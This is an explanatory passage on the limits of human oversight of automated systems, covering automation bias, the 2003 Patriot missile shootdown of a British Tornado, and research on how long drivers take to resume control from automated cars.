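Kahneman and Klein think people must supervise any formula that replaces human judgement, because conditions change. But they also cite evidence that operators become passive and less watchful when a machine is in charge, a problem called automation bias. According to Johnson, studies show that people are more likely to defer to a machine when a task is demanding, stressful and urgent, which is when an override would matter most.

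In March 2003, an American Patriot missile battery shot down a British Tornado that was returning to Kuwait from Iraq, killing its crew of two. Britain's Ministry of Defence found that the Patriot's computer had classified the aircraft as an incoming missile because its flight path matched very broad programmed criteria. The battery's crew had about a minute to overrule the computer, but they had been trained to react quickly and trust the system. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as it turned.

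People do not always use the right information, even when it is within reach. The officer who advised Rogers on air threats could have checked the Airbus's altitude on his console, but he relied on what his colleagues told him.

Drivers have even less time. In 2017, Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton asked 26 people in a simulator to take back control from an automated car when there was no emergency. They took about 2 to 26 seconds. A 2019 review of 129 studies by Bo Zhang and colleagues found that drivers took 2.7 seconds on average, in which a car on a motorway travels about 80 metres. A driver who has touched the wheel or the brake may still not have understood the danger. UN Regulation No. 157 gives drivers at least ten seconds to respond to a request to take over. A car that cuts in from the next lane may leave only two seconds, so the automated system has to respond without the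 driver.
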